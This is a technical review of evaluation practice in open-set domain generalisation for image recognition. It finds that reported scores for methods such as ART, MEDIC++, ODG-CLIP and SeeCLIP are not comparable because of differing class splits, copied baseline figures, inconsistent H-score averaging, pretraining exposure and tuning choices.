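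In their experiments, the source domain had a large effect on the accuracy of CAT-Seg, an earlier method. On the larger set of classes, it reached an mIoU of 32.4 after training on 118,000 general images with 171 classes, and 50.0 after training on about 3,000 Cityscapes images with only seven classes.

CAT-Seg compares every part of an image with every class name, then refines the similarity map by combining information from neighbouring positions. Zhao and colleagues found that a change of domain adds errors to this map, which the refinement spreads. Their method, S²-Corr, scans the map in sequence and lets the influence of earlier positions fade. If each step keeps 80 per cent of the previous signal, 11 per cent of an error remains after ten steps. S²-Corr raises mIoU from 50.0 to 53.2 on the larger set of classes and from 49.3 to 55.8 on the standard 19.

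The label "traffic cone" is more useful to a self-driving car than "unknown", but the network can only assign it if "traffic cone" is already on its list of class names. Like CLIP, the network still needs a separate way to reject objects that are not on the list.

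## How far the reported results can be compared

On PACS, ART has an H-score of 52.3, MEDIC++ has 83.55 and SeeCLIP has 99.97. Each figure comes from a different test, so the higher scores do not necessarily show rapid progress.

| | ART | MEDIC++ | SeeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-score on PACS | 52.3 | 83.55 | 99.97 |
| Source domains | One | Three | Three |
| Network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-B/32 |
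| Pretraining | ImageNet | ImageNet | Web images with captions |
| Known classes | Four | Six | Six (probably) |
| Unknown classes | Horse, house, person | Person | Person (probably) |
| Known classes in each source domain | All four | All six | Three (probably) |

The entries marked "probably" are inferred. Wang and colleagues say only that SeeCLIP's class splits are standard, but their results for earlier methods are identical to those in the ODG-CLIP paper, so they presumably used ODG-CLIP's split.

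### How much the test changes the score

Chen and colleagues' test of ART and Wang and colleagues' test of MEDIC++ both include ordinary training and CrossMatch, whose scores show that the second test is much easier. In the first, ordinary training has an H-score of 36.1 and the better version of CrossMatch has 43.0. In the second, they have 77.18 and 77.76. Ordinary training therefore scores 41 points higher in the second test, and CrossMatch 35 points higher. MEDIC++ scores only 31 points higher than ART, so that gap is not evidence that MEDIC++ is the better method.

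Wang and colleagues also tested MEDIC++ with less varied training data. The table gives closed-set accuracy and OSCR on PACS. The comparison assumes the same split into known and unknown classes throughout.

| Training data | Ordinary training | MEDIC++ |
|---|---|---|
| Three source domains, six known classes in each | 87.4 / 81.0 | 91.1 / 85.2 |
| Three source domains, four of the six in each | 79.5 / 70.1 | 85.4 / 78.4 |
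| One source domain | 59.0 / 50.2 | 72.2 / 64.2 |

Removing two classes from each source domain lowers MEDIC++'s OSCR by almost 7 points, although every known class still appears in at least one source domain. Training on a single domain lowers it by 21 points. Both drops are far larger than the 0.35-point difference between MEDIC++ and MEDIC.

Results also depend on the network. Singha and colleagues ran ODG-CLIP on PACS with three versions of CLIP's image encoder, and the H-score was 90.76 with ResNet-50, 97.23 with ViT-B/16 and 99.70 with ViT-B/32. ViT-B/16 did worse than ViT-B/32 on all six datasets, which is surprising because it divides images into smaller patches and usually does better.

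### Class splits and the single unknown class

ODG-CLIP uses the same PACS split that Shu and colleagues used for DAML, in which each of the three source domains contains three of the six known classes. The training data therefore includes only nine of the 18 possible combinations of class and domain, while MEDIC++ is trained on all 18.

The difference is larger on Office-Home. ART trains on 15 known classes and is tested on those plus 50 unknown ones. ODG-CLIP trains on 54 known classes, but only 16 of them appear in the target domain, together with 11 unknown ones. ART's H-score of 64.8 and ODG-CLIP's 96.1 are therefore results on very different tasks, even though both use Office-Home images.

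The split between known and unknown classes can also change which method scores best. When Wang and colleagues varied the number of known Office-Home classes, MEDIC++ had the best OSCR for most splits, but with 30 known classes it scored lower than a simpler variant that matches gradients only across classes.

With "person" as the only unknown class, unknown accuracy on PACS measures how well a model rejects people. It allows a fair comparison of two methods on that class in a new style, but does not show how well either would reject horses or houses. Suppose a model classifies 90 per cent of known objects correctly and rejects 99 per cent of people but only 60 per cent of horses and houses. Its H-score is 94 if only people are unknown, and 81 if all three classes are unknown and equally common. Testing on more pictures of people would make the score of 94 more precise but would not bring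 it closer to 81.

ODG-CLIP's VLCS test has the same limitation, since "person" is the only unknown class there too. Experimenters could instead make each PACS class the unknown one in turn. With four target domains, this would take 28 training runs per method.

### MEDIC's results in the wrong table

Wang and colleagues state that the older methods in SeeCLIP's comparison, including MEDIC, use ResNet-18. They report an accuracy of 89.81 and an H-score of 83.03 for MEDIC on PACS. Wang and colleagues' MEDIC++ study reports the same figures, but for MEDIC with ResNet-50 and with all six known classes present in every source domain.

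The mismatch began with ODG-CLIP, in which Singha and colleagues also describe the older methods as using networks like ResNet-18 and print the same two figures for MEDIC. Their supplementary results list accuracy and H-score for each of the four target domains, and all eight values match the ResNet-50 results to two decimals. A new experiment would almost certainly have produced different numbers, so they must have copied the ResNet-50 results.

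ODG-CLIP also seems to reuse earlier results on Digits-DG. The 83.28 and 66.30 it lists for MEDIC match results from a small convolutional network with six known digits and four unknown ones, whereas ODG-CLIP's own split has seven known and three unknown.

The effect on the comparison is large. The table gives accuracy and H-score on PACS for MEDIC and for MixStyle, which mixes the styles of training images.

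| Method | In ODG-CLIP's comparison | In MEDIC++'s comparison |
|---|---|---|
| MixStyle | 63.35 / 48.30 | 89.77 / 78.09 |
| MEDIC | 89.81 / 83.03 | 89.81 / 83.03 |

MEDIC appears to beat MixStyle by 35 points of H-score in one comparison and by 5 in the other. Its lead over DAML varies similarly. In ODG-CLIP's results, that lead is 31 points on PACS and 11 on Digits-DG, but between 1 and 5 on the other four datasets.

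MEDIC would probably have scored lower with ResNet-18 and fewer classes per domain, so this error makes the lead of the newer methods, ODG-CLIP and SeeCLIP, look smaller than it should. The tables also misstate how much MEDIC improved on earlier methods.

CuMix and MixStyle have identical scores on Multi-Dataset, 42.18 for accuracy and 46.91 for H-score, which also looks like a copying error. SeeCLIP's comparison repeats these scores.

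### An arithmetic check on averaged H-scores

Most published H-scores are averages over several pairs of source and target domains. The mean of several H-scores cannot exceed the H-score of the mean accuracies, because averaging the accuracies first lets opposite imbalances cancel out. For example, if a model has known and unknown accuracies of 90 and 10 per cent in one experiment and 10 and 90 in another, each H-score is 18, and so is their mean. The mean accuracies are both 50, which gives an H-score of 50.

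Chen and colleagues' preprint reports 72 H-scores for image classification, from 18 methods or versions on four datasets. Five of these scores break the rule by more than rounding can explain.

| Method | Dataset | Known / unknown accuracy | Printed H-score | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROS | Digits | 20.1 / 48.6 | 34.9 | 28.4 |
| SHOT | Office-Home | 52.5 / 32.4 | 44.3 | 40.1 |
| DICE | PACS | 44.0 / 53.4 | 49.2 | 48.2 |
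| MEMO | PACS | 37.9 / 52.3 | 44.5 | 44.0 |
| Ordinary training | PACS | 52.3 / 27.0 | 36.1 | 35.6 |

SHOT and MEMO are adaptation methods. The known accuracy of 20.1 per cent printed for ROS on Digits is probably a misprint. ROS's printed average over the four datasets is 47.7 per cent, which requires 32.7 on Digits. An H-score of 34.9 is also possible with 32.7 but not with 20.1.

The discrepancy in SHOT's results is harder to explain, because its averages agree with the printed values. Chen and colleagues may have mistyped a number before averaging, or taken the H-score and the accuracies from different runs. They may also have averaged accuracy on known classes by class for one column and over all images for the other.

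None of these five errors affects ART's own scores, but another inconsistency does. The H-scores on Digits seem to have been calculated in two ways. In 11 of the 18 rows, including both versions of ART, the printed H-score is within 0.1 points of the H-score of the mean accuracies. Averaging separate H-scores for each target domain would give this result only if the ratio of known to unknown accuracy were almost the same in every domain, which is very unlikely for 11 rows at once. In six other rows, including both versions of CrossMatch, the printed H-score is 3 to 11 points lower than the H-score of the mean accuracies, as we would expect from averaging separate H-scores. The remaining row is ROS.

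Chen and colleagues seem to have combined results averaged in two different ways. The next table gives every H-score recalculated from the printed mean accuracies. ADA and MEADA are the two kinds of adversarial augmentation used with CrossMatch.

| Method | PACS, printed / recalculated | Digits, printed / recalculated | Average of four datasets, printed / recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossMatch with ADA | 43.0 / 50.4 | 39.9 / 50.6 | 45.0 / 49.9 |
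| CrossMatch with MEADA | 42.7 / 50.2 | 38.7 / 49.0 | 46.4 / 51.0 |
| One Ring-S | 41.5 / 46.4 | 40.3 / 40.3 | 53.9 / 55.2 |
| ART | 52.3 / 52.6 | 44.6 / 44.6 | 60.1 / 60.1 |

ART still has the best average, but its lead over One Ring-S falls from 6.2 points to 4.9. On PACS, its lead over CrossMatch falls from 9.3 points to 2.1, and on Digits CrossMatch overtakes it by 6 points. Averaging the separate H-scores would be better, because a developer will deploy a model in one domain at a time and opposite failures in two domains do not cancel out. However, the table does not include the results of every experiment, which are needed to calculate that average.

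Known accuracy cannot exceed closed-set accuracy, because the option to reject can only remove correct answers. SeeCLIP's closed-set accuracy on PACS is 99.90, so its H-score should be at most 99.95 even with perfect rejection, but Wang and colleagues report 99.97. Their ablation of the losses gives 99.7 for the same complete model. If 99.7 is correct, SeeCLIP has no lead over ODG-CLIP on PACS. Similarly, ODG-CLIP's reported H-score for sketches is 99.67, but its accuracy of 99.17 allows at most 99.58. These tiny excesses could come from different ways of averaging known accuracy, but they make differences of a few tenths of a point meaningless.

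### What the networks saw before training

Even with identical splits, a model's pretraining data may include the "unknown" classes or "unseen" domains. CLIP's results on PACS suggest how much this matters. The table compares the closed-set accuracy of CLIP, using hand-written prompts and no training on PACS, with that of MEDIC++ after training on three PACS domains.

| Target | CLIP without PACS training | MEDIC++ |
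|---|---|---|
| Photo | 99.75 | 97.58 |
| Painting | 96.87 | 93.25 |
| Cartoon | 98.65 | 87.58 |
| Sketch | 85.38 | 85.98 |

CLIP's lead is largest on cartoons, which are common on the web, and disappears on sketches. In Singha and colleagues' results on DomainNet, CLIP names 82.9 per cent of known objects correctly in photographs but only 13.9 per cent in Quickdraw's doodles. PACS may therefore be easy for CLIP partly because its styles are well represented in CLIP's training data, but these comparisons cannot separate the effect of familiarity with a style from that of the difficulty of the pictures.

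In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested how much of CLIP's performance on supposedly new styles comes from having seen those styles in training. They filtered LAION, a large web collection of images and captions, into one set of natural images and another of renditions such as drawings, and trained CLIP models on them. They found that in-domain training images explained a significant part of the performance.

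Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that supervised pretraining on ImageNet can also leak information about the test data. They recommend pretraining without labels or training from scratch, and testing on more than one unseen domain.

A model that saw an object in pretraining may still fail to reject it when its name is missing from the list of classes. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) found in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that vision-language models often gave such objects one of the listed names, and that adding more names did not solve the problem. CLIP's H-score on PACS is likewise far below its accuracy. Pretraining exposure therefore casts more doubt on claims about new domains than on claims about rejection without further training. But a method that trains an "unknown" prompt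 on generated images, as ODG-CLIP and SeeCLIP do, can also use information about the withheld classes that CLIP and the image generator learned in training.

It makes sense to allow pretraining when choosing between complete systems, because deployed models are pretrained too, and a developer who can use CLIP has no reason to start from random weights. But this justifies relying on the scores only if the objects and styles met in use are about as common on the web as those in the benchmark, which is not true of a rare piece of debris filmed by an infrared camera. If the aim is to find out which training technique works best, all methods must also use the same pretraining.

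### Choosing a model without target data

A fair test also requires that the target domain not be used to choose training settings, the final model or the threshold. If ten equally good versions of a model have H-scores that vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, choosing the one that scores best on the target domain will raise the reported H-score by about 1.5 points on average. For comparison, MEDIC++ leads MEDIC by 0.5 points of H-score on PACS.

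Wang and colleagues select models on held-out source images, which avoids the most direct form of this problem. But accuracy on these images does not measure how well a model handles a new style or rejects unknown classes, and a more accurate model does not always reject better.

Training settings are a less visible source of differences. On six datasets without unknown classes, MEDIC++ averages 62.9 per cent accuracy with standard settings and 64.9 with settings chosen by Wang and colleagues. They credit the 2-point gain to the one-vs-all classifiers, but they also changed the training settings, for example by doubling the number of training steps on DomainNet. Their open-set experiments use the tuned settings. If they tuned the older methods less carefully, part of MEDIC++'s lead comes from tuning.

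ODG-CLIP is also sensitive to its settings. With the artistic images of Office-Home as the target, Singha and colleagues obtained H-scores from 91.8 to 95.9 by varying only the lengths of the two learned prompts. Their main experiments use a length of four, which they describe as a convention from earlier work. Choosing the length from these target results would have given the method an unfair advantage.

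ART uses the same norm penalty and the same weight for updating prototypes on all datasets, which limits how far Chen and colleagues could have tuned it to any one target. They do not explain how they chose these values. They apply an entropy threshold to the adaptation methods they compare with ART, so a poorly chosen threshold may account for part of ART's lead.

With several source domains, a developer could simulate both domain shift and category shift without target images by withholding one domain and one known class, then choosing the settings that work best on the withheld data. PACS with three source domains and six known classes allows 18 such combinations. A threshold chosen this way could still fail if the target differed more from the sources than the sources differ from one another. With a single source domain, the developer could withhold only a class.

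### Reruns and shared benchmarks

A score that appears in several papers may come from a single experiment. The ART and DEBUG papers both report 43.0 for CrossMatch on PACS, with the same accuracies on known and unknown classes. Both probably copied these figures from an earlier publication.

The closest things to independent replications are reruns by groups with a competing method. Hu and colleagues got a low score for ODG-CLIP on a different test, and Peng and colleagues got a low score for MEDIC with a larger network, so neither score confirms or refutes the original result. Such reruns are useful warnings, but a group has less reason to tune a rival's method than its own.

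Results in plain domain generalisation are easier to compare because DomainBed, a shared benchmark, specifies the network, the range of training settings to search and acceptable ways to select a model. Wang and colleagues used this protocol to compare ordinary training with 11 specialised methods on six datasets. Ordinary training averaged 61.3 per cent accuracy, which was higher than six of the methods and only 1.1 points below the best. The open-set results of ART, MEDIC++ and SeeCLIP do not come from a shared protocol like this, so it is unknown how much of their lead over ordinary training would remain under one.
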